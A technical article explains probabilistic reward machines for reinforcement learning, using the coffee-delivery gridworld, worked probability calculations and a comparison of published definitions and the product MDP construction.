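# Probabilistic reward machines as task specifications for reinforcement learning agents

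## Markov decision processes and rewards that depend on history

A probabilistic reward machine is an automaton that specifies a task for a reinforcement learning agent. It reads a stream of labels describing what just happened in the agent's environment, moves between a handful of internal states partly at random, and outputs a reward at each step. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. Most of the theory assumes that each reward depends only on the present situation, but in many ordinary tasks the reward also depends on what happened earlier. Reward machines let a designer specify such tasks exactly and still use the standard learning methods. The probabilistic kind extends an older deterministic kind, and both build on the Markov decision process.

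### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts in an environment one step at a time. It has a finite set of states $X$ with a starting state $x_I$, a finite set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$ and a reward function $R$. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$, the environment moves to a next state $x'$ with probability $P(x,a,x')$, and the agent receives the reward $R(x,a,x')$. Neither function depends on earlier states or actions. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, for the model to be accurate, the state must include every detail of the past that affects what happens next.

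A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid x)$$

The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of its rewards from step $t$ onward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the fourth step adds $0.9^3 = 0.729$ to the return at the start. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the return finite when a task never ends. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

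Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the agent compares policies by their expected return, or value. There are two versions, one for a state and one for an action in a state:

$$V_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid x_t = x], \qquad Q_\pi(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid x_t = x,\ a_t = a]$$

The values of an optimal policy, written $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

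$$Q^*(x,a) = \sum_{x'} P(x,a,x')\,\bigl[R(x,a,x') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(x',a')\bigr]$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states the agent might reach. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value.

A learning agent usually does not know $P$, so it cannot solve this equation directly. Q-learning estimates $Q^*$ from experience instead. After each step from $x$ to $x'$ with reward $r$, the agent moves its current estimate a little way toward what it has just observed:

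$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a') - Q(x,a)\bigr]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves an estimate. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and all estimates begin at 0. The first time an action finishes the task and earns a reward of 1, its estimate rises to 0.1, with no future reward to add. The next time the agent takes the action leading up to that one, the earlier action's estimate rises to $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.009$. The reward's effect moves back one step at a time, so tasks that give a reward only at the end of a long sequence can be slow to learn.

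Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, list the conditions under which Q-learning converges to an optimal policy: rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace ($\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty$ and $\sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$). The guarantee also requires the reward to be Markovian, meaning it depends only on the latest transition.

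### Coffee first, then the office

The usual example of a non-Markovian reward comes from the office gridworld in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018). The gridworld is a floor plan with a coffee machine, a mail room, an office and some fragile decorations. The agent must fetch coffee and then deliver it to the office. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with a grid of 12 by 9 cells. The state $x$ is the agent's position, and the actions are up, down, left and right.

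An agent starts at cell (4,6). There is coffee one cell to the left, at (3,6), and the office is two cells down, at (4,4). If the agent goes left, right, down, down, it delivers the coffee and should receive a reward of 1. If it goes straight down twice, it arrives without coffee and should receive 0. But both paths end with the same transition, from (4,5) down to (4,4). A reward function $R(x,a,x')$ assigns a single number to that transition, so both arrivals get the same reward.

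Rewarding the agent whether or not it brings coffee teaches it to skip the coffee, since the direct walk is shorter. Adding a reward at the coffee machine does not fix this, because that reward would also ignore history, and the agent could collect it repeatedly by stepping off the cell and back on.

The policy has the same problem as the reward. On the successful walk, the agent passes through (4,6) twice, and the correct move is left the first time and down the second. A policy that depends only on position cannot make that switch, so at best it randomises between the two moves and wastes steps.

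The task needs a history-dependent reward, which is a function of the whole sequence $x_0 a_0 x_1 a_1 \cdots x_{t+1}$ of states and actions so far. Such tasks are fairly ordinary. Krug and Neider describe an agent that must collect wood before it can fill a machine with it. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) consider a self-driving car that earns its reward on reaching a destination only if it obeyed the right-of-way rules at every intersection along the way.

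A different choice of state can fix this problem. If the state includes a bit for "carrying coffee" as well as the agent's position, the two arrivals at the office become different states with different rewards. The methods for these tasks all do something similar, but it is hard to do well for every new task. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) observed in *Rewarding Behaviors* that finding a good way to enlarge the state generally takes "considerable cleverness", especially when the designer also wants to keep the enlarged state space small. A reward machine supplies the extra memory in a standard form and keeps it separate from the model of the environment.

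### Propositions and labels

The machine does not read raw states. It reads a short description of each step, built from propositions. A proposition is a yes-or-no statement about the environment, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". Write $\mathsf{AP}$ for the set of propositions that the designer has chosen. For the coffee task three are enough:

- $c$: the agent is at a coffee machine;
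- $o$: the agent is at the office;
- $d$: the agent is on a decoration, which breaks.

A label is the set of propositions that are true at one step. The labelling function $L$ turns each step in the environment into its label:

$$L : X \times A \times X \to 2^{\mathsf{AP}}$$

Here $2^{\mathsf{AP}}$ is the set of all subsets of $\mathsf{AP}$. Moving left from (4,6) to (3,6) gives $L\bigl((4,6), \text{left}, (3,6)\bigr) = \{c\}$, and a move into an unmarked corridor cell gives the empty label $\{\}$. The successful walk therefore produces the label sequence $\{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$, and the direct walk produces $\{\}, \{o\}$, even though both walks end with the same transition.

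In their 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues let the label depend only on the new state. Later work lets it depend on the whole transition, which covers events such as pressing a button.

If the designer leaves the proposition for coffee out of the labelling function, the two walks yield the same final label preceded only by empty labels, and no sensible specification over those labels can distinguish them. Parac and colleagues state the general requirement that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. Krug and Neider regard the labelling function as the main practical obstacle to using reward machines, because an expert has to write one for each environment, and standard reinforcement learning environments do not come with one. The function must also be accurate. Most work assumes that it detects events perfectly, but real sensors make errors.

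### The deterministic reward machine

A deterministic reward machine has a finite set of machine states $Y$, an initial state $y_I$, and two functions:

$$\tau : Y \times 2^{\mathsf{AP}} \to Y, \qquad \varrho : Y \times 2^{\mathsf{AP}} \to \mathbb{R}$$

When the machine is in state $y$ and reads a label $\ell$, it moves to exactly one next state, $\tau(y,\ell)$, and outputs the reward $\varrho(y,\ell)$. The machine state serves as the task's memory and keeps only a summary of the agent's progress.

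Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, call this a simple reward machine. It outputs a number at each step, while their general version outputs a reward function of $x$, $a$ and $x'$. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a machine with one state can express any Markovian reward, while Krug and Neider say that reward machines cannot express even Markovian rewards without a suitable labelling function. These claims are compatible because the first is about the general version, which still has access to the environment's states, and the second is about simple machines, which get only labels and so need a separate proposition for a cell with a special reward.

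The coffee-delivery machine in the 2018 paper has four states. It starts in $y_0$, where the agent has no coffee, and moves to $y_1$ once the agent has some. It moves to $y_2$ if the agent breaks a decoration, after which the agent can receive no more reward, and to $y_3$ when the agent completes the delivery.

| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_0$ (no coffee yet) | neither $c$ nor $d$ | $y_0$ | 0 |
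| $y_0$ | $c$ and not $d$ | $y_1$ | 0 |
| $y_0$ | $d$ | $y_2$ | 0 |
| $y_1$ (carrying coffee) | neither $o$ nor $d$ | $y_1$ | 0 |
| $y_1$ | $o$ | $y_3$ | 1 |
| $y_1$ | $d$ and not $o$ | $y_2$ | 0 |
| $y_2$ (decoration broken) | any label | $y_2$ | 0 |
| $y_3$ (coffee delivered) | any label | $y_3$ | 0 |

On the successful walk from (4,6), the machine runs as follows.

| Step | Move | Label | Machine state | Reward |
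|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, to (3,6) | $\{c\}$ | $y_0 \to y_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | right, to (4,6) | $\{\}$ | $y_1 \to y_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | down, to (4,5) | $\{\}$ | $y_1 \to y_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | down, to (4,4) | $\{o\}$ | $y_1 \to y_3$ | 1 |

On the direct walk, the machine reads $\{\}$ and then $\{o\}$. The second label contains neither $c$ nor $d$, so the machine stays in $y_0$ and gives no reward. The final transition in the grid is the same as before, and the reward differs because the machine state differs.

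Position and machine state together now determine the reward and the best move. At (4,6), the agent should go left if the machine is in $y_0$ and down if it is in $y_1$. The pairs $(x,y)$ act as the states of an ordinary MDP, called the product MDP, so Q-learning applies to them unchanged.

Machines can also contain loops. Another example in the 2018 paper rewards the agent for patrolling four marked locations in order. The machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the last location, then returns to its initial state for the next round. Because a reward machine has finite memory, it can distinguish histories only by patterns that a regular expression could describe, which include sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions. It cannot base rewards on how many times the agent has visited a cell if that number can grow without limit.

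### Where the idea comes from

The automaton is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. In 1955 George Mealy published *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits*, on the design of switching circuits with memory. A Mealy machine, named after him, is a finite-state machine whose output depends on its current state and current input. Xu and colleagues point out that a simple reward machine is exactly a Mealy machine whose inputs are labels and whose outputs are real numbers.

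The problem that the machine solves goes back at least to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove. Their motivating case also involved coffee: a robot should earn a reward for delivering it only if someone had asked for it. They wrote rewards as formulas in a temporal logic that looks backward, so that whether a formula is true depends on what has already happened. The designer attaches a number $r_i$ to each formula $\varphi_i$, and at every step the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far:

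$$R(x_0, \ldots, x_n) = \sum \{\, r_i : \varphi_i \text{ is true of } x_0, \ldots, x_n \,\}$$

Under the formula "coffee is being delivered now, and at some point there was a request", a single request is enough for every later delivery to be rewarded. To reward only the first, the formula must also require that no delivery has taken place since the request. Bacchus and colleagues automatically constructed an equivalent MDP from such formulas by attaching to each state a further formula that records the relevant part of the past. This attached formula has the same function as the machine state in a reward machine.

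Their work was on planning, where the transition probabilities are known in advance. Toro Icarte and colleagues extended the idea to agents that have to learn by acting, and argued that these agents should see the structure of the reward function. Reinforcement learning ordinarily treats this function as a black box that the agent can only sample. But someone has to program it, even for a robot in the real world, so there is little reason to hide its structure. An agent with access to the coffee machine's four states can know from the start that the task has two stages, and learning algorithms can use this.

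### When the outcome is partly chance

A deterministic reward machine returns one fixed sequence of rewards for each sequence of labels. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, Topper et al., 2021) changes the coffee task so that the coffee machine malfunctions 10% of the time and makes weak coffee, which earns 0 on delivery. An agent that walks left, right, down, down still produces the labels $\{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$, but its last reward is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so no deterministic machine reading those labels can reproduce this reward distribution.

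Chance can affect progress through a task as well as the reward at the end. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, mention keys that need several turns before a door opens and access cards that need several swipes. Every attempt produces the same label, but only some attempts advance the task. To describe this, $\tau$ must give a probability for each possible next state.

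## The parts of a probabilistic reward machine

Most later work on probabilistic reward machines starts from the definition that Dohmen and colleagues published at the planning conference ICAPS in June 2022. In this definition, a machine has six parts:

$$H = (\mathsf{AP}, \Gamma, Y, y_I, \tau, \varrho)$$

- $\mathsf{AP}$ is the set of propositions, so the machine's inputs are the labels in $2^{\mathsf{AP}}$.
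- $\Gamma$ is a finite set of real numbers, the rewards that the machine can output.
- $Y$ is the finite set of machine states.
- $y_I$ is the initial machine state.
- $\tau : Y \times 2^{\mathsf{AP}} \times Y \to [0,1]$ gives the transition probabilities. When the machine is in $y$ and reads $\ell$, it moves to $y'$ with probability $\tau(y,\ell,y')$. For each $y$ and $\ell$, these probabilities sum to 1.
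- $\varrho : Y \times 2^{\mathsf{AP}} \times Y \to \Gamma$ gives the reward $\varrho(y,\ell,y')$ for that move.

When a step in the environment produces the label $\ell = L(x,a,x')$, the machine draws its next state $y'$ from $\tau(y,\ell,\cdot)$ and outputs $\varrho(y,\ell,y')$.

Chance can therefore enter a step in two places. $P$ gives the probabilities of the next environment state, and $\tau$ gives those of the reward machine's next state. The reward machine's draw depends only on $y$ and $\ell$, which limits what a designer can express with a given set of propositions. If a building has two coffee machines and one fails more often, the designer needs a separate proposition for each, because a single proposition $c$ for both cannot capture the difference.

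If every $\tau(y,\ell,y')$ is 0 or 1, the machine is deterministic. Each pair $(y,\ell)$ then has only one possible next state $y'$, so the reward can be written as $\varrho(y,\ell)$, as in a simple reward machine.

### Machine states and regions of the map

The labelling function divides the map into regions, each made up of the cells that produce the same label when the agent enters them. In the office gridworld, the propositions $c$, $o$ and $d$ give four regions: the coffee machine $\{c\}$, the office $\{o\}$, the decorations $\{d\}$ and everywhere else $\{\}$. The mail room belongs to the last of these because no proposition mentions mail. (Where labels also depend on the action or the previous cell, a region is a set of transitions $(x,a,x')$.)

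Entering the same region can affect the task differently depending on the current machine state. The machine's edges define these effects. There is an edge from $y$ to $y'$ on label $\ell$ whenever $\tau(y,\ell,y') > 0$, and the edge carries that probability and the reward $\varrho(y,\ell,y')$. To find what entering a room does, one looks up the room's label among the edges leaving the current machine state.

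In the probabilistic coffee task, for example, there is a 10% chance that the coffee is weak. Dohmen and colleagues drew a reward machine with five states for this task. The table below keeps the state numbers of the deterministic coffee machine and adds $y_4$ for weak coffee. The reward is 0 where the table gives none.

| Machine state | Elsewhere $\{\}$ | Coffee machine $\{c\}$ | Office $\{o\}$ | Decoration $\{d\}$ |
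|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_0$ (no coffee yet) | stay | to $y_1$ with probability 0.9, to $y_4$ with probability 0.1 | stay | to $y_2$ |
| $y_1$ (carrying good coffee) | stay | stay | to $y_3$, reward 1 | to $y_2$ |
| $y_4$ (carrying weak coffee) | stay | stay | to $y_3$, reward 0 | to $y_2$ |
| $y_2$ (decoration broken) | stay | stay | stay | stay |
| $y_3$ (coffee delivered) | stay | stay | stay | stay |

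The office column has a different entry for each stage of the task. An agent that arrives without coffee makes no progress and incurs no penalty. An agent with good coffee earns 1 and finishes, while an agent with weak coffee finishes with 0. After the agent breaks a decoration, reaching the office has no effect. The task "ends" in $y_2$ and $y_3$ only in the sense that the machine stays in that state forever and outputs 0.

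The table does not depend on the floor plan. If someone moves the coffee machine to another room, $L$ changes but every entry stays the same. To change the task, the designer edits an entry. For example, an agent with weak coffee cannot exchange it, because the reward machine stays in $y_4$ on $\{c\}$. If that entry matched the one for $y_0$, except that a failed draw left the reward machine in $y_4$, a second visit would raise the chance of holding good coffee from 0.9 to $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$.

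Bourel and colleagues use chance in a similar way in their laundry gridworld, where the agent carries clothes from a basket in the upper hall to a washing machine in the lower hall. An attempt to use the washing machine succeeds with probability 0.95 if the agent has an access card and 0.01 if it doesn't. The location is the same in both cases, and the reward machine's state determines which probability applies.

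### Guards on the edges

The table covers only the four labels that occur on this map, but $\tau$ has to cover all eight labels that three propositions allow. A full table for $\tau$ would have $5 \times 8 \times 5 = 200$ entries. Designers avoid writing out every entry by putting a guard on each edge, a logical formula that stands for every label satisfying it. For example, the guard $\neg c \wedge \neg d$, "neither coffee nor decoration", stands for both $\{\}$ and $\{o\}$. With guards, the drawing by Dohmen and colleagues needs only 12 edges.

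Guards can conflict when two propositions are true at once. In that drawing, the state for good coffee has one edge with the guard $o$ and another with the guard $d$, each with probability 1. On the label $\{o,d\}$ both guards would hold, and the probabilities would sum to 2. This label never occurs in the office gridworld, where no cell is both an office and a decoration, but the machine would be ill-defined on a map with such a cell. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid the problem in their deterministic machine by writing the delivery guard as $o \wedge \neg d$, so that breaking a decoration takes precedence.

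*Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same problem for a task in which the agent may bring either coffee or soda to the office. The coffee machine also fails 10% of the time, and bad coffee earns 0.1 instead of 1, while soda always earns 1. The coffee edges have the guard $c \wedge \neg s$, where $s$ is the proposition for soda, so a label with both drinks leads only to the soda branch. On the label sequence $\{c,s\}, \{\}, \{o,c\}$, the reward machine therefore moves to the soda state with certainty, stays there for a step, and outputs 1 at the office. If the designer had left $\neg s$ off the coffee edges and put $\neg c$ on the soda edge, the coffee branch would have taken precedence.

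### The probability of a reward sequence

A probabilistic reward machine turns a label sequence into a distribution over reward sequences. The earlier coffee walk from cell (4,6), for example, has the label sequence $\{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$.

The only uncertain step is the first one, so the machine has two possible runs:

| Run | Probability | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| $y_0 \to y_1 \to y_1 \to y_1 \to y_3$ | $0.9 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.9$ | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
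| $y_0 \to y_4 \to y_4 \to y_4 \to y_3$ | $0.1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.1$ | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With $\Gamma = \{0,1\}$, there are 16 reward sequences of length four, and the other 14 have probability 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return of this walk is $0.9 \times 0.9^3 = 0.6561$, compared with 0.729 when the coffee machine never fails.

Listing runs by hand becomes impractical when many steps are uncertain, since the number of runs can double with every draw. Dohmen and colleagues give a matrix formula that does the same sum. Each pair of a label $\ell$ and a reward $r$ has its own matrix $\mathbf{H}(\ell,r)$, with one row and one column per machine state. The entry in row $y$ and column $y'$ is $\tau(y,\ell,y')$ if that move outputs exactly $r$, and 0 if it outputs anything else. Given the labels, the probability of a whole reward sequence is then

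$$p_H(r_1, \ldots, r_n \mid \ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n) = \mathbf{y}_I \left( \prod_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{H}(\ell_k, r_k) \right) \mathbf{1}$$

The matrices appear in the order of the steps. The row vector $\mathbf{y}_I$ has a 1 for the initial state and 0 elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column vector of ones that sums the entries at the end.

With the states in the order $y_0, y_1, y_2, y_3, y_4$, the walk needs these matrices:

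$$\mathbf{H}(\{c\},0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9 & 0 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\mathbf{H}(\{o\},1) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \mathbf{H}(\{o\},0) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

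The matrix $\mathbf{H}(\{\},0)$ is the identity, because every state stays where it is on the empty label and outputs 0.

Multiplying the initial vector $(1,0,0,0,0)$ by $\mathbf{H}(\{c\},0)$ gives $(0,\ 0.9,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.1)$. The two empty labels leave this vector unchanged. If the final reward is 1, multiplying by $\mathbf{H}(\{o\},1)$ gives $(0,0,0,0.9,0)$, whose entries sum to 0.9. If the final reward is 0, multiplying by $\mathbf{H}(\{o\},0)$ gives $(0,0,0,0.1,0)$, whose entries sum to 0.1. Both sums match the hand calculation.

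At every stage, each entry of the vector is the probability that the machine has output the chosen rewards so far and is now in the corresponding state. Tracking these probabilities matters more when several runs lead to the same rewards. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, Lin and Zhang (2024) describe a warehouse robot that collects an item and delivers it for a reward. There is a 20% chance that the item is not ready and a 10% chance that the delivery point is occupied, either of which makes the robot wait.

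A machine can express a wait as an edge from a state back to itself. Suppose that it makes a fresh draw on every step and that a delivery earns 1. Let the robot spend two steps at the pickup point and then two at the delivery point. After the first step, the robot has the item with probability 0.8. After the second, the probability is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$, the sum of two different runs that both output 0, 0. The full distribution is:

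| Rewards | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | $0.96 \times 0.9 = 0.864$ |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | $0.96 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.0864$ |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | $0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0496$ |

### What it means to encode a reward function

So far the machine has been the specification. One can also begin with an environment that already has a history-dependent reward function and ask whether a given machine describes it correctly. In the setting of Dohmen and colleagues, the environment's reward function takes the label history and returns a distribution over rewards. Write $R(\ell_1 \cdots \ell_k)(r)$ for the probability that the reward at step $k$ is $r$. The machine $H$ encodes $R$ if, for every label sequence and every reward sequence of the same length,

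$$p_H(r_1, \ldots, r_n \mid \ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} R(\ell_1 \cdots \ell_k)(r_k)$$

In the coffee task, $R$ gives a reward of 0 with probability 1 after each of the first three labels of the walk. After the fourth, it gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The product for the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1 is $1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.9$, which matches the machine's probability. The equality must hold for all label sequences, including those that no walk on the map can produce.

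Different machines can encode the same function. The five-state machine makes its random draw at the coffee machine, but a four-state machine can make it at the office instead. Its states are no coffee, carrying coffee, and two final states. On $\{o\}$ it moves from the carrying state to one final state with probability 0.9 and reward 1, or to the other with probability 0.1 and reward 0. A broken decoration leads to the final state that goes with reward 0. Every label sequence has the same distribution over rewards as in the five-state machine. When Dohmen and colleagues ran their learning algorithm on the coffee task, it found a machine of this four-state form, with estimated probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09.

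The four-state machine needs two final states, even though they behave identically, because $\varrho$ allows only one reward per edge. Two possible rewards for the same state and label therefore require two different next states. In this machine, the reward always identifies the next state, a property called reward-determinism. The five-state machine lacks this property because both outcomes at the coffee machine give a reward of 0. If an agent can see the state of the five-state machine, it can also learn before reaching the office that the coffee is weak.

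The right-hand side of the definition of encoding is a product, so the rewards at different steps must be independent given the label sequence. The coffee task satisfies this condition because no label sequence has more than one uncertain reward. The warehouse task violates it, because the robot cannot deliver one item twice and the machine therefore gives probability 0 to the rewards 0, 0, 1, 1. To match the machine at each step separately, $R$ would have to give reward 1 a probability of 0.864 at the third step and 0.0864 at the fourth, and the product of these is about 0.075 rather than 0.

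So the warehouse machine encodes no reward function of this kind, though it fully specifies the task. Theorems that assume a machine encodes $R$ do not cover it as they stand. A simple fix is to let $R$ take the earlier rewards as input along with the labels. Every probabilistic reward machine would then encode some reward function, because the machine fixes the probability of each reward given the labels and earlier rewards.

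### How the published definitions differ

The name "probabilistic reward machine" covers several definitions, which differ mainly in what the reward depends on. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) gives the earliest. This preprint, by the same six authors as the ICAPS paper, attaches the reward to the current state and label, $\varrho(y,\ell)$. The next state is random, but the reward is the same whichever state the machine moves to. The five-state reward machine for the coffee task fits this definition because it makes its random draw at the coffee machine and outputs the reward later. The four-state version does not fit, and neither does the warehouse machine, which has to output 1 if the delivery goes through and 0 if the robot must wait. With a single initial state, the preprint's machine cannot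 make the first reward random.

The 2022 definition attaches the reward to the edge and includes the older definition as the special case in which $\varrho(y,\ell,y')$ is the same for every $y'$. Its formula also pairs each reward with its own label, which fixes two faults in the preprint's mathematics. First, the preprint computes the probability of a reward from a matrix summed over all labels, so with three propositions its probabilities for the first reward add up to 8. Second, the preprint's test for encoding compares the reward at step $k$ with the labels only up to step $k-1$. By that test, the reward at the end of the coffee walk could not depend on whether the agent had just entered the office.

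Bourel and colleagues assign each state and label a distribution over rewards between 0 and 1, written $\nu(y,\ell)$. The machine draws the reward from $\nu(y,\ell)$ and, independently, the next state from $\tau(y,\ell,\cdot)$. This allows continuous rewards, which a finite $\Gamma$ rules out, but the reward no longer depends on the next state. In the warehouse, a robot at the delivery point would receive 1 with probability 0.9 and, independently, complete the delivery with probability 0.9, so in 9% of attempts it would earn the reward and still be holding the item. Their laundry task avoids this problem because the uncertain event happens at the washing machine, and the reward comes only after the agent has returned the card and the basket.

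If $\nu(y,\ell)$ has only finitely many possible rewards, a machine that follows the 2022 definition can reproduce it by having one copy of each next state for each reward, though this makes the machine larger.

In Bourel and colleagues' definition, the empty label never changes the machine state, so a task cannot advance just because time passes. Labels depend on the current environment state and the action, $L(x,a)$, not the next state. On a slippery floor, a label can therefore mark the agent's arrival at the coffee machine only one step later. They note that labels could also depend on the next state.

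| Definition | Reward | Label | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velasquez and colleagues | one number per state and label, $\varrho(y,\ell)$ | $L(x,a,x')$ | finite reward set |
| Dohmen and colleagues | one number per edge, $\varrho(y,\ell,y')$ | $L(x,a,x')$ | finite reward set |
| Lin and Zhang | one number per edge, between 0 and 1 | $L(x,a,x')$ | no initial state or reward set listed; episodes of fixed length |
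| Corazza and colleagues | one number per edge | $L(x,a,x')$ | terminal states that stop the interaction |
| Bourel and colleagues | a distribution per state and label, $\nu(y,\ell)$ | $L(x,a)$ | the empty label never changes the machine state |

Lin and Zhang define their edge reward as a distribution but use it as a number throughout, so it works like the 2022 definition.

For an agent that sees both the environment state and the machine state, it makes no difference to the best policy whether the reward sits on the edge or on the state and label. Such an agent maximises expected return, and one can replace the edge rewards by their average:

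$$\bar\varrho(y,\ell) = \sum_{y'} \tau(y,\ell,y')\,\varrho(y,\ell,y')$$

If a delivery attempt with an item in hand succeeds with probability 0.9, a warehouse machine that outputs 0.9 for every such attempt, successful or not, gives every policy the same expected return as one that outputs 1 for each success. The choice still matters to anyone who has to infer the machine or its current state from the rewards, because a reward of 1 shows that the delivery succeeded, whereas 0.9 is output either way.

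Two related models are easy to confuse with probabilistic reward machines. The stochastic reward machines in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) have noisy rewards but deterministic transitions. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) uses "probabilistic reward machine" for a broader model, in which the agent can sometimes choose the machine's next state and the machine can change state without reading a label.

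## Combining the machine with the environment into one decision process

A probabilistic reward machine reads labels from an environment that has random transitions of its own, and an agent has to account for both to find a good policy. The standard approach runs the machine alongside the environment and treats the two as a single larger MDP, the product MDP, whose states are the pairs $(x,y)$. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) calls this the "synchronized product", since both parts change state at every step, and Toro Icarte and colleagues call it the cross-product.

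### One step of the product

Suppose that the environment is in state $x$ and the machine is in state $y$. A step then runs in this order:

1. The agent sees the pair $(x,y)$ and takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid x,y)$.
2. The environment moves to $x'$ with probability $P(x,a,x')$.
3. The labelling function turns this move into the label $\ell = L(x,a,x')$.
4. The machine reads $\ell$ and draws its next state $y'$ from $\tau(y,\ell,\cdot)$.
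5. The agent receives the reward $\varrho(y,\ell,y')$, and the next step starts from $(x',y')$.

There are two random draws, one after the other, so their probabilities multiply:

$$P'\bigl((x,y),a,(x',y')\bigr) = P(x,a,x')\cdot\tau\bigl(y,L(x,a,x'),y'\bigr)$$

For a fixed pair and action, these probabilities sum to 1 because the $\tau$ terms sum to 1 for each $x'$ and the $P$ terms sum to 1 over all $x'$. The product starts in $(x_I,y_I)$ and has the same actions as the environment.

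The reward depends on the whole transition from one pair to the next:

$$R'\bigl((x,y),a,(x',y')\bigr) = \varrho\bigl(y,L(x,a,x'),y'\bigr)$$

Dohmen and colleagues give this formula but declare $R'$ to be a function of the label alone. That cannot be right, because the agent receives 1 for the label $\{o\}$ when it carries good coffee and 0 when the coffee is weak. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines the reward on transitions between pairs, as the formula requires, though its machines are deterministic.

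Many algorithms work with the expected reward of an action, which averages over both draws:

$$\bar R'\bigl((x,y),a\bigr) = \sum_{x'} P(x,a,x') \sum_{y'} \tau\bigl(y,L(x,a,x'),y'\bigr)\,\varrho\bigl(y,L(x,a,x'),y'\bigr)$$

Lin and Zhang's lemma for this quantity omits $\tau$. For example, suppose their warehouse robot is at the delivery point with an item in hand and is certain to stay there for the next step. Its expected reward is 0.9, the probability that the delivery succeeds, but the printed formula gives 1 because it adds the possible rewards of 1 and 0 without weighting them. The error does not affect their algorithm, which weights each reward by the estimated probability of the whole product transition and so includes $\tau$. Lin and Zhang credit the lemma to an earlier paper by Bourel and colleagues on deterministic machines, where $\tau$ is unnecessary because each label leads to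 only one next state. The formula in Bourel and colleagues' later work on probabilistic machines also needs no $\tau$, because the reward there depends only on the machine's current state and the label.

Papers also differ on when the machine reads a label, which changes the product. Bourel and colleagues let the label depend only on $x$ and $a$, so the next states of the environment and the machine are drawn independently. With labels $L(x,a,x')$, the machine's next state depends on $x'$. Kazemi and colleagues define the machine to read the label of the state the agent is leaving. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) labels the state the agent enters, but adds a dummy step at the start so that the machine also reads the first state's label. An agent that starts at the coffee machine therefore starts with coffee under that convention, but without it under the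 convention here, because the machine reads nothing until the agent acts.

### Why the pair restores the Markov property

Take any history of pairs and actions up to step $t$. The probability of the next pair is

$$\Pr\bigl(x',y' \mid x_0,y_0,a_0,\ldots,x_t,y_t,a_t\bigr) = P(x_t,a_t,x')\cdot\tau\bigl(y_t,L(x_t,a_t,x'),y'\bigr)$$

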